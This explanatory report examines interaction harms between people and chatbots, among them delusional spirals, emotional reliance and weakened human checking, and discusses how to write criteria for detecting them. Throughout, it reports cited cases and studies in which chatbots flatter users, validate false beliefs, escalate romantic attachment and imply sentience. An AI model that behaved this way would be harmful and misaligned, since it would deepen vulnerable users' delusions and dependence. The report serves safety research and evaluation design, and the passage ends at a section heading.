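# Harms that arise from human-AI interaction, and how to set and revise the criteria for identifying them

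## What interaction harms are and why testing a model alone misses them

An interaction harm depends on how a person and an AI system respond to each other, and neither would produce it alone. Most of the known examples involve chatbots that run on large language models. A person may come to hold a false belief more firmly, rely on the chatbot in place of friends, or stop making decisions without it. Safety testers have mostly sent a model one message and judged its reply. This method can miss interaction harms because often no single reply is bad.

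In an invented case, a machinist who has started sleeping four hours a night asks a chatbot how batteries store charge, and it explains correctly. A week later he describes a battery he has designed, and the chatbot praises his curiosity and lists things to test. In the third week he writes that his wife doubts the idea, and the chatbot sympathizes and remarks that new ideas often meet resistance. In the fifth week he asks for help with a resignation letter, and it writes a good one. By the seventh week he has no job, has spent his savings on lithium cells and believes that a carmaker is watching his house. A safety rater who read any one of the several hundred replies alone would find a chemistry explanation, encouragement, sympathy or a competent letter, and would pass it.

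*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a milder example, a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply passes the standard tests while the student's decisions and attachments slowly shift. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) says that what unites the reported cases "is not a defective sentence". It also argues that removing warm phrases probably wouldn't help, since a cool reply can do the same damage as a warm one if both are available without limit. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it fits the case of the machinist, whose trouble did not come from the wording of the replies.

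The definition excludes deliberate misuse. Ibrahim and colleagues separate cases where the user intends harm, such as using a model to plan a biological attack, from cases where the user does not. In one of their examples of unintended harm, a person relies on an empathetic model for mental health support and delays seeing a professional. In another, someone trusts a biased model's judgement and makes a discriminatory hiring decision, so the person harmed may not be the user. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) similarly excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and examines models that work as intended but still produce harmful replies in ordinary conversation.

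A plain defect in the model is not an interaction harm either. If a model states the wrong dose of a drug, a pharmacist can spot the error in the reply without knowing who read it.

### Harm that belongs to the combination

An obvious objection is that every harm from a chatbot involves a user, so either all of these harms are interaction harms or none are. Even when a chatbot states the wrong dose of a drug, the error harms only someone who takes that dose.

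The table gives invented figures for harms per 100,000 users over a fixed period. The "agreeing" system is sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

| | Neutral system | Agreeing system |
|---|---|---|
| Steady user | 1 | 2 |
| User entering a manic episode | 10 | 60 |

The agreeing system alone adds 1 harm per 100,000 users to the baseline of 1, and the manic episode alone adds 9. If the two effects simply added up, users with both would suffer 1 + 1 + 9 = 11 harms per 100,000. They suffer 60, so the other 49 are due to the combination. Epidemiologists call this difference the interaction contrast and calculate it as 60 − 10 − 2 + 1. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* gives the formula.

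The same sum can be done for the wrong dose, again with invented figures. Steady users suffer 1 harm with a correct system and 51 with the faulty one, while users entering a manic episode suffer 10 and 60. The fault therefore adds 50 harms and the manic episode adds 9. With the baseline of 1, these make 60, as before, but this time the combination adds no further harm. The harm required a user, but it came from the model's defect.

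Medicine has real cases of the first pattern. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a 2007 guide for medical researchers, gives the example of oral contraceptives and a gene variant, factor V Leiden, which both raise the risk of blood clots in the veins. Relative to 1 for women with neither, the odds ratio is 3.7 for women with only the first and 6.9 for women with only the second. Adding the effects predicts 9.6 for women with both, but the observed figure is 34.7, an excess of 25.1. Multiplying the effects predicts 25.7, which leaves a smaller gap, but the guide reports a consensus that the additive scale suits public health better because it reflects absolute risks, meaning numbers of people.

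An excess in this calculation shows that two things matter jointly, but not how. For example, a system that recommended penicillin to everyone would show a large excess among people with a penicillin allergy, even if no conversation took place. An interaction harm, by definition, requires the person and the system to respond to each other, so that each message changes what comes next. Only the sequence of messages can establish that. The calculation also describes groups, so nobody can tell which of the 60 harmed users in the table make up the excess of 49.

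The excess is easy to miss. If one user in a thousand is entering a manic episode, the excess of 49 shrinks to about 0.05 per 100,000 when averaged over all users. A tester who recruits ordinary volunteers will see harms go from 1 to 2, if the study is large enough to detect any. In a service with 100 million users, the same excess is 49 people.

### The main kinds

Five kinds of interaction harm come up most often:

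- A delusional spiral is a run of exchanges in which user and chatbot strengthen each other's commitment to a false belief.
- Emotional reliance is attachment to an AI system at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.
- Surrendered judgement is the habit of letting the system settle choices and values that the user would otherwise have worked out.
- Lost skill is what follows when a person hands over a task for so long that they can no longer do it well alone.
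- Weakened checking happens when someone whose job is to review an AI system's output reads less and approves more.

Interaction harms overlap, and one person can suffer several at once. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) distinguishes three harms that emotional reliance can cause, which are harm to the user's own psychological state, harm to particular relationships, and a broader loss of social ties. Some researchers use a measure that spans these categories. They score conversations for disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

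General catalogues of AI risk give these harms a modest place. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications into seven domains. The fifth, human-computer interaction, has two subdomains, "overreliance and unsafe use" and "loss of human agency and autonomy". It holds 7% of the risks, and 49% of the source documents touch on it, up from the 41% that MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, gave for the first version. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) puts the total above 1,700 risks and keeps the seven domains. These percentages measure how much people write about a risk, not how often it does damage. The domains also overlap, since a chatbot that confirms a false belief could equally be classed under misinformation.

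TIME used an AI tool to sort incident reports and found that those in the human-computer interaction category rose in 2025, while reports of AI misinformation and discrimination fell. The interaction reports included cases of what the press calls ChatGPT psychosis. Press attention probably accounts for some of the rise.

### What a test of the model alone leaves out

Before the current wave of incidents, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed three layers of evaluation. Capability tests cover the system and its output, human-interaction tests cover what happens to people who use it, and systemic tests cover its effects on society, the economy and the environment. For misinformation, a capability test counts how often a model produces false statements. Finding out whether people believe them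 takes a study of users, because belief depends on who is reading and how the application labels its content. A systemic test would examine whether public trust in the media suffers.

The argument for testing more than the model comes from safety engineering. Engineers used to check each component for ways it could fail and assume that these checks together covered the whole system. Weidinger and colleagues, drawing on the engineer Nancy Leveson, argue that this approach fails when software and people interact with a lot of freedom. They also surveyed the safety evaluations they could find up to October 2023 and found that most tested the capability layer and few tested human interaction.

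*AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the point more bluntly. Its main example is a phishing email whose text is an ordinary work message about a deadline. The malicious part is the attachment or the linked page, which the model never receives, so to refuse all phishing emails it would have to refuse to write emails. The essay is mostly about misuse, though people sometimes cite it in support of interaction-level testing. It excludes overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice from its scope, and adds that studying models does make sense for those harms.

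*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. In the invented table, for example, replacing the agreeing system with the neutral one, a change the developer makes in the model, cuts harms among users entering a manic episode from 60 to 10. A change to the model alone may therefore be enough to reduce a harm that can only be identified by looking at both the user and the model.

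Ibrahim and colleagues turned the general complaint into three specific faults in current evaluations.

Most evaluations score one output for one input, but interaction harms are gradual, and replies that look harmless on their own can add up. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, distinguish compositional behaviour, which becomes worrying only through repetition, from emergent behaviour, which appears only after several turns. If a model starts to claim human longings at the fifth turn, a tester will catch it by running longer conversations, even when scoring each reply separately. But to catch what happened to the machinist, the tester has to score the conversation as a whole.

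Multi-turn tests existed when Ibrahim and colleagues wrote, but in many of them testers played attackers, and the machinist was not an attacker. More suitable tests have appeared since. ImpactBench tested ten models in 48,540 conversations with simulated users, which are AI models instructed to play a person with a given history and state of mind. An automated judge, an AI model that applies written criteria in place of a human rater, scored the transcripts. The models avoided the harmful behaviours in 53.1% of evaluations. Each conversation ran to six turns, which is an improvement on single-turn tests but still far shorter than seven weeks of interaction.

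Current evaluations also assume a single "universal" user. Researchers or paid crowdworkers write a standard set of prompts, and the resulting score is applied to everyone. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and finance advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then had an automated judge rate the same replies twice, once for a generic user and once with a profile of a particular person. With the profile, the rating for highly vulnerable people fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"), while the rating for people of low vulnerability stayed the same or rose slightly. Adding up to five facts about the user to the prompt, so that the model could adapt its advice, did not close the gap.

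That result went in the same direction in all three models and both subjects. Its size is less reliable, because the team did not formally check the judge against human experts, and a judge that has just read a list of hardships may mark down almost any advice. The study also used single questions and answers. It shows that the safety of a reply depends on who receives it, which is half of what the definition requires.

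The remaining fault is what Ibrahim and colleagues call weak construct validity, which means that a test does not measure what it is supposed to measure. A rater can establish that a reply contains manipulative language, but cannot tell from the reply alone whether that language changed a reader's decision.

Models can identify medical conditions far more reliably when tested alone than when people use them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 UK adults were given medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did worse than a control group that used whatever it liked, usually a web search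 or existing knowledge. Users often left symptoms out of their first message, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Even when a model mentioned one, many users left it out of their answer. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, and newer ones may well ask better questions. But results on the medical exam questions that developers use as benchmarks gave almost no indication of where people would fail.

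Static tests are still useful. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that once an experiment with people has linked a pattern of language to an effect, testers can use static tests to look for that pattern, which takes few resources. A test with human participants can also be static, for example when volunteers only rate single replies.

### Terms for the work of finding cases

To find these harms, an organisation needs criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether a message, a conversation or a period of use counts as a case of a given harm. A taxonomy is an organised set of criteria, with definitions, degrees of severity and examples. Testers sometimes omit the definitions. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks, 21.7% of which did not define what they were meant to measure. Cha (2026), by contrast, worries in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI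 Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that auditors define harm too early, before they have seen real people use the system.

Human raters or automated judges then apply the criteria and flag apparent cases. Prevalence is the share of messages, conversations or users that are true cases. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases, and recall is the share of true cases that are flagged. Raters' standards change as they see more cases, which researchers call criteria drift, so counts from March and September may not measure the same thing. Results can also depend on how testers reach the model. Many use its API, the developer interface, which lacks some features and safeguards of the consumer app that most people use.

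## How harm builds up between a person and an AI system

Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, divide harm from chatbots into single-turn, multi-turn and long-term harm. A single-turn harm comes from one reply that is wrong in itself, as when a chatbot helps someone in crisis to hurt themselves. A multi-turn harm builds up over a conversation in which no single reply is bad enough to flag. A long-term harm develops over months of use and changes what a person wants, notices or expects from other people, often without the person realising it.

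The line between multi-turn and long-term harm is blurry. Ifländer and colleagues class over-dependence as multi-turn, though it can take months to develop. The division still helps an organisation decide where to look. A single-turn harm shows in a message and a multi-turn harm in a conversation, while a long-term harm may show only in months of use or in the person's life outside the chat. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, adds that some people deteriorate through lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from others while the text stays unremarkable. Two people can also write much the same words in very different states of mind.

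### How a false belief grows in conversation

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a paper by psychiatrists and AI researchers, describes a feedback loop that starts when a person brings a suspicion to a chatbot. Like most people, they give more weight to evidence that fits what they already suspect. The chatbot replies fluently, confidently and agreeably. The person takes the reply as independent confirmation and returns with a firmer statement, which becomes part of the conversation history and so shapes the next reply. In a transcript, the user grows more certain and the chatbot challenges them less often.

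The loop often starts with everyday tasks. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a 2026 review, describes people who first use a chatbot for work or study, find it helpful, and move on to personal or philosophical subjects because they trust it and don't fear its judgement.

Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, argue that chatbots not only agree with users but also copy their vocabulary and sentence structure, and generate new material from their history and ideas. In one case they cite from press reports, a man asked ChatGPT to scan a restaurant receipt for hidden messages. It reportedly found references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil, details that go beyond simple agreement. They present their account as a hypothesis and say that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

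In psychiatry, *folie à deux* is a delusion that two people share and reinforce. Augustin and colleagues accept the term only as a metaphor for interactions between a person and a chatbot, because a chatbot has no beliefs to pass on.

To test whether the loop could arise, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 ten-turn conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. One copy played a worker whose team had gone to lunch without them, and the other played a chatbot with one of six personas. Another copy rated the paranoia in each message. Paranoia on either side predicted paranoia in the other side's next message, with coefficients of 0.37 from chatbot to user and 0.45 from user to chatbot. No human took part, and some of the personas were written to encourage paranoia, so the experiment shows that the loop can occur but provides little evidence of how often it does.

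### A mathematical model of the spiral

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) considered a user who reasons perfectly from what she believes about the chatbot, to test whether only a careless or irrational person could fall into such a loop.

There are two hypotheses, for example that vaccines are safe (H = 1) or dangerous (H = 0). In the model H = 1 is true. The user starts with a prior of 50% for each. Every round has four steps:

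1. The user states an opinion, which the model draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two facts from the world. Each fact supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π it replies sycophantically, choosing whichever claim, true or invented, most raises her belief in the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
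4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

In the model, sycophancy is a number, π. At π = 0 the bot is impartial, and at π = 1 it tries to please the user with every reply.

In the basic version the user is naive and assumes π = 0. Her update rule is then

new odds of the falsehood = old odds × P(reported fact | H = 0) / P(reported fact | H = 1).

A fact that supports the falsehood has probability 0.6 if the falsehood is true and 0.4 if it is not, so it multiplies the odds by 1.5. A fact that supports the truth divides them by 1.5. Suppose she voices the false opinion three times in a row and the bot validates it each time.

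| Round | Belief in the falsehood before | Odds after the reply | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 2.25 | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | 3.375 | 77% |

Chandra and colleagues define a delusional spiral as a rise in this belief over time, and call the spiral catastrophic if the belief reaches 99% within 100 rounds. Reaching 99% takes 12 more confirming replies than contradicting ones.

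Beliefs run away because what the user believes affects what she says, which affects what she hears. The table alone doesn't explain this, since contradicting replies could cancel the confirming ones. If p is her belief in the falsehood, the chance that the next reply supports it is π × p + (1 − π) × 0.4. At π = 0.5, this chance is 45% when she is undecided, 50% when p is 60%, and 55% when p is 69%. Once p is above 60%, the next reply is more likely than not to support the falsehood, and a single confirming reply brings an undecided user to 60%.

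| Rate of sycophancy (π) | Belief above which replies favour the falsehood | Users who reach 99% belief in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | under 1% |
| 0.5 | 60% | about 31% |
| 0.7 | 54% | about 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

The team simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π. They report a rate close to zero at π = 0, a significant increase at π = 0.1, and 50% at π = 1. The two middle rates in the table come from solving the model with its published settings. They matter because Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for the sycophancy of leading models in 2025. At π = 1, nearly all the other users become equally certain of the truth, although they have no better grounds for their certainty.

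A control simulation used a bot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. This bot also misled some users, but fewer at every level, so the harm depends partly on the link between what a user says and what the bot tells her.

### Why truthful replies and warnings are not enough

A bot that never invents anything can still choose which of its two facts to report. At least one of them supports the falsehood 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), whereas a randomly chosen fact does so 40% of the time. The user goes wrong because she treats a selected fact as a random one. With the same settings, about 15% of naive users reach 99% belief in the falsehood when the bot always selects facts to please them. That rate is far below 50% but far above the impartial bot's.

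Warning the user helps more. The informed user knows exactly how the bot works but not how sycophantic it is (π), and she starts by treating every value of π as equally likely. When the bot first agrees with her, she allows for flattery, so her odds of being right rise by a factor of 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, instead of 1.5, and her belief rises to 53% instead of 60%. She still moves because an honest bot would also agree with her more often if she were right. When the bot contradicts her, she knows the reply was impartial, so she gives it full weight and lowers her estimate of π. Later agreement then moves her more, so a sycophantic bot can become more convincing by occasionally disagreeing.

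For this user, the rate of catastrophic spirals is significantly above the baseline for an impartial bot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate falls once π reaches 0.6, because heavy flattery is easy to detect. It is higher when the bot can only select true facts than when it can invent them, probably because selection leaves fewer statistical signs.

These remaining effects are small. The simulated rates for informed users all stay below 2%. Bayes' rule also guarantees that a user with a correct picture of the bot can reach 99% belief in a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. So the model gives strong support to the claim that naive users are at risk, and much weaker support to the claim that informed users are. Chandra and colleagues argue that small increases still matter when a service has a billion users.

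### How far the model fits real users

The model does not literally describe ordinary users. If it did, about a third of them would end up certain of something false, which is far more than actually do. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 people (0.013%) in whom chatbot use had worsened psychosis. The search missed cases where no clinician recorded the chatbot use, but even if the true number were a hundred times higher, the rate would still be near 1%.

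Part of the gap comes from how likely users think the idea is at the start. Most people doubt that a carmaker is watching their house. A user who starts at 1% confidence will seldom raise the idea, and she needs 23 net confirming replies to reach 99%, compared with 12 for an undecided user.

Real users also hear from other people. Suppose that for every chatbot reply, the user hears one randomly chosen fact from an impartial friend. At π = 0.5, the combined evidence now favours the falsehood only when her belief in it is above 80%, rather than 60%, so she needs about four net confirming replies to pass the threshold. If she then stops seeing the friend, the threshold drops back to 60%. This may be why isolation comes up so often in reported cases, though isolation can also be an early symptom of illness.

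People can also close the app, which the simulated user never does in 100 rounds. They can distrust the chatbot too, but that has not always protected them. Chandra and colleagues note that Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a mathematical discovery, both suspected their chatbots of flattery but kept talking to them.

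The paper treats its ideal Bayesian reasoner as an upper limit on how well humans could resist spiraling, but that limit holds only for people who try to learn from the chatbot. A user who ignores everything it says would never spiral, and so would do better than the ideal reasoner even without reasoning well.

### What the chat logs show

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for the loop in 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. An AI model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The team then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later messages more likely to be delusional, and this effect fades with every turn.

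| Path | Turns until half of one message's push has faded | Average accumulated push (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages on the chatbot's | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot's messages on the user's | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User's messages on the user's own later ones | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's messages on its own later ones | 2.52 | 1.09 |

An effect of 1.09 roughly triples the odds that a message endorses a delusion. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on them. When the team removed the chatbot's effect on the user from the statistical model, the model fitted the data much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom). The chatbot's messages therefore help predict what the user will write next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages.

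The largest influence came from the chatbot's own earlier messages. Chandra and colleagues' model leaves this influence out, because its bot reacts only to the user's latest opinion. A real chatbot that has called a theory revolutionary tends to keep treating it that way, even if the user's latest message is neutral. A sycophancy test that measures only how a model responds to a user's opinion would miss this.

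One side's messages may predict the other's without causing them, because a lasting topic or a long role-play could drive both. Human raters judged that about a third of the user messages the AI labelled delusional were not delusional. All 19 people had also suffered serious episodes, so the figures cannot show how the same patterns play out in the millions of conversations that end well.

### Attachment that displaces other people

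Emotional reliance grows when a person, often a lonely one, shares private troubles with a system that responds warmly at any hour and requires little in return. In the companion chats that *From Reliance to Overreliance* examined, participants expressed dependency after disclosing their problems and receiving support. One was sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else".

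Hours of use are a poor sign of dependence, because a person can use a chatbot a great deal without being harmed. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' use of companion chatbots, defines dependence by what became secondary to the chatbot. One user talked to it almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another woke to find the site unavailable and had a panic attack. An organisation can see such signs only when users write about them or use the service through the night.

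Chatbots can also escalate a user's attachment. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after either side sent a romantic message. The romance may have prolonged the conversations, or users who were already absorbed may have been more likely to turn romantic.

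Ifländer and colleagues argue that the damage can extend to the capacity for friendship. Human relationships involve misunderstanding, repair and the risk of loss. Someone who gets used to a companion without these may find people harder to tolerate, which would also harm the user's partner or friends, even though they never used the system. The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence about which causes which. Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies that link heavy chatbot use with loneliness and dependence, but the most isolated participants drove that link. Lonely people may use chatbots more. Both explanations could be true, in which case loneliness and chatbot use would reinforce each other in another loop.

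### Handing over decisions and checking less

With personal decisions, the build-up of harm shows as a change in what the person asks for. Someone who began by asking how to raise a problem with a sister may later ask whether to see her at all, and then send the message that the chatbot drafts. Both contribute, the person by asking for a verdict and the system by giving a definite one after hearing only one side of the story. Sharma and colleagues, as summarised by Augustin and colleagues, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for potential distortion of beliefs, values and actions. Beliefs were distorted mainly through sycophantic validation, followed by false precision about things nobody could know. Severe distortion of beliefs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and was more common when the subject was personal.

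According to Ifländer and colleagues, a person whose values have shifted in this way may be unable to notice the change, since she has also stopped noticing what she used to care about. This is a reason not to wait for complaints. But if the person's own approval doesn't count as evidence, an outsider has to decide which of her preferences are really hers.

Automation bias is the tendency to check a system less because it is usually right. An AI system contributes to this bias through its good record and through text that sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong. Augustin and colleagues cite findings that users overestimate AI accuracy and that longer explanations raise users' confidence even when the answers are no better.

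In a hypothetical case, a claims officer reviews 1,000 AI decisions a month, of which 2% are wrong. She reads every file and catches 90% of the errors, so 2 of the 20 get through. The developer then halves the error rate to 1%. Because she now rarely finds an error, she reads only one file in ten and catches about 1 of the 10 errors. The other 9 get through, so more than four times as many people receive a wrong decision, even though the system makes half as many errors.

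Her own experience won't correct her, because she notices only about one error a month and may conclude that the system is wrong once in a thousand times, when the true figure is ten in a thousand. Her loss of care is visible in the work records, as shorter reading times and fewer changes to the AI's decisions. Unlike the chatbot in a delusional spiral, the system doesn't respond to her loss of care, so this is a borderline case of interaction harm. If the developer used her approvals as training data, her loss of care would affect the system too.

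### Long context, memory and personalisation

In most chatbots, the underlying model stays the same during a conversation, but the text it receives grows to include everything both sides have written. Early flattery therefore becomes part of the text the chatbot uses to produce later replies. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, and tests of conversation length support this.

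Memory lets the loop continue from one conversation to the next. A chatbot with memory can begin from last week's conclusions, while one without it starts from nothing and may give the user a sober second opinion. Morrin proposes that evaluators track whether a chatbot recalls something about the user, then validates it, then escalates. Some users want this continuity enough to create it themselves. Moore and colleagues describe one who got the chatbot to write a ritual message that preserved its personality, then pasted the message into new conversations.

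Personalisation means adapting replies to the information the system has about the user. In Chandra and colleagues' terms, it could let the bot validate an opinion that the user has not stated. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured the effect using real chat histories. For two weeks, 38 US college students used a study chatbot in place of their usual one, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without these histories, and an automated judge recorded whether each reply found any fault with the person asking.

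A short memory profile of the user raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with the profile but became 25% more agreeable with the user's full conversations. Synthetic conversations unrelated to the user also made it 15% more agreeable, so input length alone may have an effect in some models. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the profile or the user's conversations, which suggests developers can avoid the increase.

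The team also tested two of the models for drift in political explanations, and found that the explanations moved towards the user's views only where the model could infer those views correctly. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personalisation increases emotional attunement, but that its effect on independence of judgement depends on the role the model is playing. Perhaps a system can personalise its responses and still disagree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses invented personas and varies the user profile and the conversation history separately to measure how much each contributes.

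Evidence that memory has injured anyone is much weaker. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports submitted to a support group, the Human Line Project. In most of the 86 reports with a date, harm began between April and September 2025. ChatGPT gained memory across chats that April, but the dates cannot separate this explanation from three others. OpenAI acknowledged the same month that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. The number of users was also growing, and the survey opened in August, when recent cases were freshest in people's minds.

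### Who starts the loop

Some clinicians think the user's illness usually comes first. Delusions have long drawn on current technology, and a 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. People with psychosis also tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence, so each agreeable reply from a chatbot may push them further into a delusion. In the Vanderbilt records, 25 of the 28 patients had previously taken psychiatric medication. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and triggered new symptoms in previously healthy people in only 3.

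Case reports show how hard it is to isolate a chatbot's role in causing harm. *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman with new-onset psychosis whose delusions returned three months later. By then she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted prescription stimulants and continued to use chatbots intensively, and any of these could have contributed to the relapse.

In the opposing account, training makes the spiral a product of normal operation. Developers ask people to rate replies and then train the model towards the highly rated ones. People like to hear that they are right, so the model learns to agree with every user, ill or not. Supporters of this account can cite the timing, since 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, though chatbot use was also rising. They can also cite the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, in which only 32.4%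 mentioned an earlier mental illness and 5.9% an earlier psychosis, while raters suspected a first illness in 44.9%.

Those percentages are uncertain because nearly half of the reports came from family, partners and friends, whose form did not ask about earlier diagnoses. Among people who reported their own case, 54.7% had a psychiatric diagnosis and 8.4% had a psychotic one. The two raters also agreed poorly on what counted as a first illness (a kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement).

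Each side's main evidence also comes from a sample that favours its conclusion. Bergson and colleagues counted only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, which leaves out anyone who held a delusion fed by a chatbot for two months and recovered without seeing a psychiatrist. The Human Line Project attracts people who already believe that a chatbot harmed them. One finding in the Vanderbilt study fits neither account neatly. Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among patients whose chatbot use was harmless, but many of the 17 had been unwell before in other ways.

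Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist who co-wrote the chat-log study by Moore and colleagues, told Scientific American in *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that AI can set off the spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. The logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed suggest a similar division, in which users' messages produced the sharper jumps towards delusion and the chatbot's messages kept it going for longer. The study covered only 19 people, too few to show how often the first jump would have faded without a chatbot to sustain it.

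## Writing the first criteria

Before a rater can say whether the machinist's chats contain a delusional spiral, someone has to decide whether the rater should judge him, the chatbot or the exchange between them. They also have to decide how much of the history the rater reads, whether to require evidence of injury, how many levels of severity to use, and which kinds of ordinary use don't count.

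### The user, the system or the exchange

A criterion about the user's state, such as "the user says they cannot get through the day without the chatbot", describes the harm most directly. It can identify harm even when there was nothing wrong with any of the model's replies. But the rater has to infer a state of mind from text, and the developer can't learn from the result what the model should have done differently.

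The system's behaviour is easier to judge because the transcript records all of it, and a fault in that behaviour suggests what to fix. But the same behaviour affects people differently. Praise for a home-made battery does not harm a hobbyist who sleeps well. A rule against such praise would flag many harmless chats, but allowing it would mean missing cases like the machinist's.

Judging the exchange fits the definition of an interaction harm best, but it is the hardest option for raters, who have to follow both sides at once. Moore and colleagues used a less demanding approximation, labelling user and chatbot messages separately and then calculating how often one label followed another within three messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, for example, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely as usual to claim or imply that it was sentient. The method finds only short sequences of behaviours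 that the researchers had chosen to label.

Another approach is to classify the role the system plays. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp et al., 2026) proposes R-MHSafe, a taxonomy for AI counsellors. Its four roles depend on who starts the harmful course of the conversation and how directly the AI takes part.

| | AI takes part directly | AI takes part indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| AI starts it | Perpetrator | Instigator |
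| User starts it | Facilitator | Enabler |

Lee and colleagues cross these roles with seven kinds of harm, giving 28 harmful behaviours. The harms are toxic language, false statements, gaslighting, inducing dependency, blaming the client, treating normal reactions as illness, and dismissing the client's concerns. For dependency, a chatbot that tells a client she needs nobody else is a perpetrator, and one that goes along with her when she says she would rather talk to it than to her friends is an enabler. They need different fixes because the perpetrator has to stop encouraging dependency, while the enabler has to learn to question it when the client expresses it.

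In long conversations, it is often unclear who introduced which idea. The machinist brought up the battery, but the chatbot was the first to say that new ideas meet resistance. For a first version, labeling the user and the system separately is probably safer, because analysts can combine the labels later but can't recover them from a single judgment of the whole exchange.

### A message, a conversation or weeks of use

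A single message takes seconds to read, and a large service can sample millions of them. Moore and colleagues rated single messages, showing the rater the three preceding messages for context. A whole conversation takes longer to read but shows any escalation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated whole conversations in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of disempowerment potential among users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Privacy restrictions prevented them from linking conversations by the same user.

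Emotional reliance and delusional spirals often take weeks to develop, so it would be better to judge them over a period of use. To do that, an organisation has to store and link people's private conversations, which some users would consider a harm in itself. It will still miss whatever they write in a rival's product. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time.

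The unit also changes what a rate means. Suppose a million people have 13 million conversations between them, and 1 conversation in 1,300 is a case. Those 10,000 cases could belong to 10,000 people with one each or to 200 people with 50 each, and the rate per conversation would be the same. The first situation calls for a change to the model's ordinary behaviour, while the second might call for help for those 200 people.

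### Injury or the potential for it

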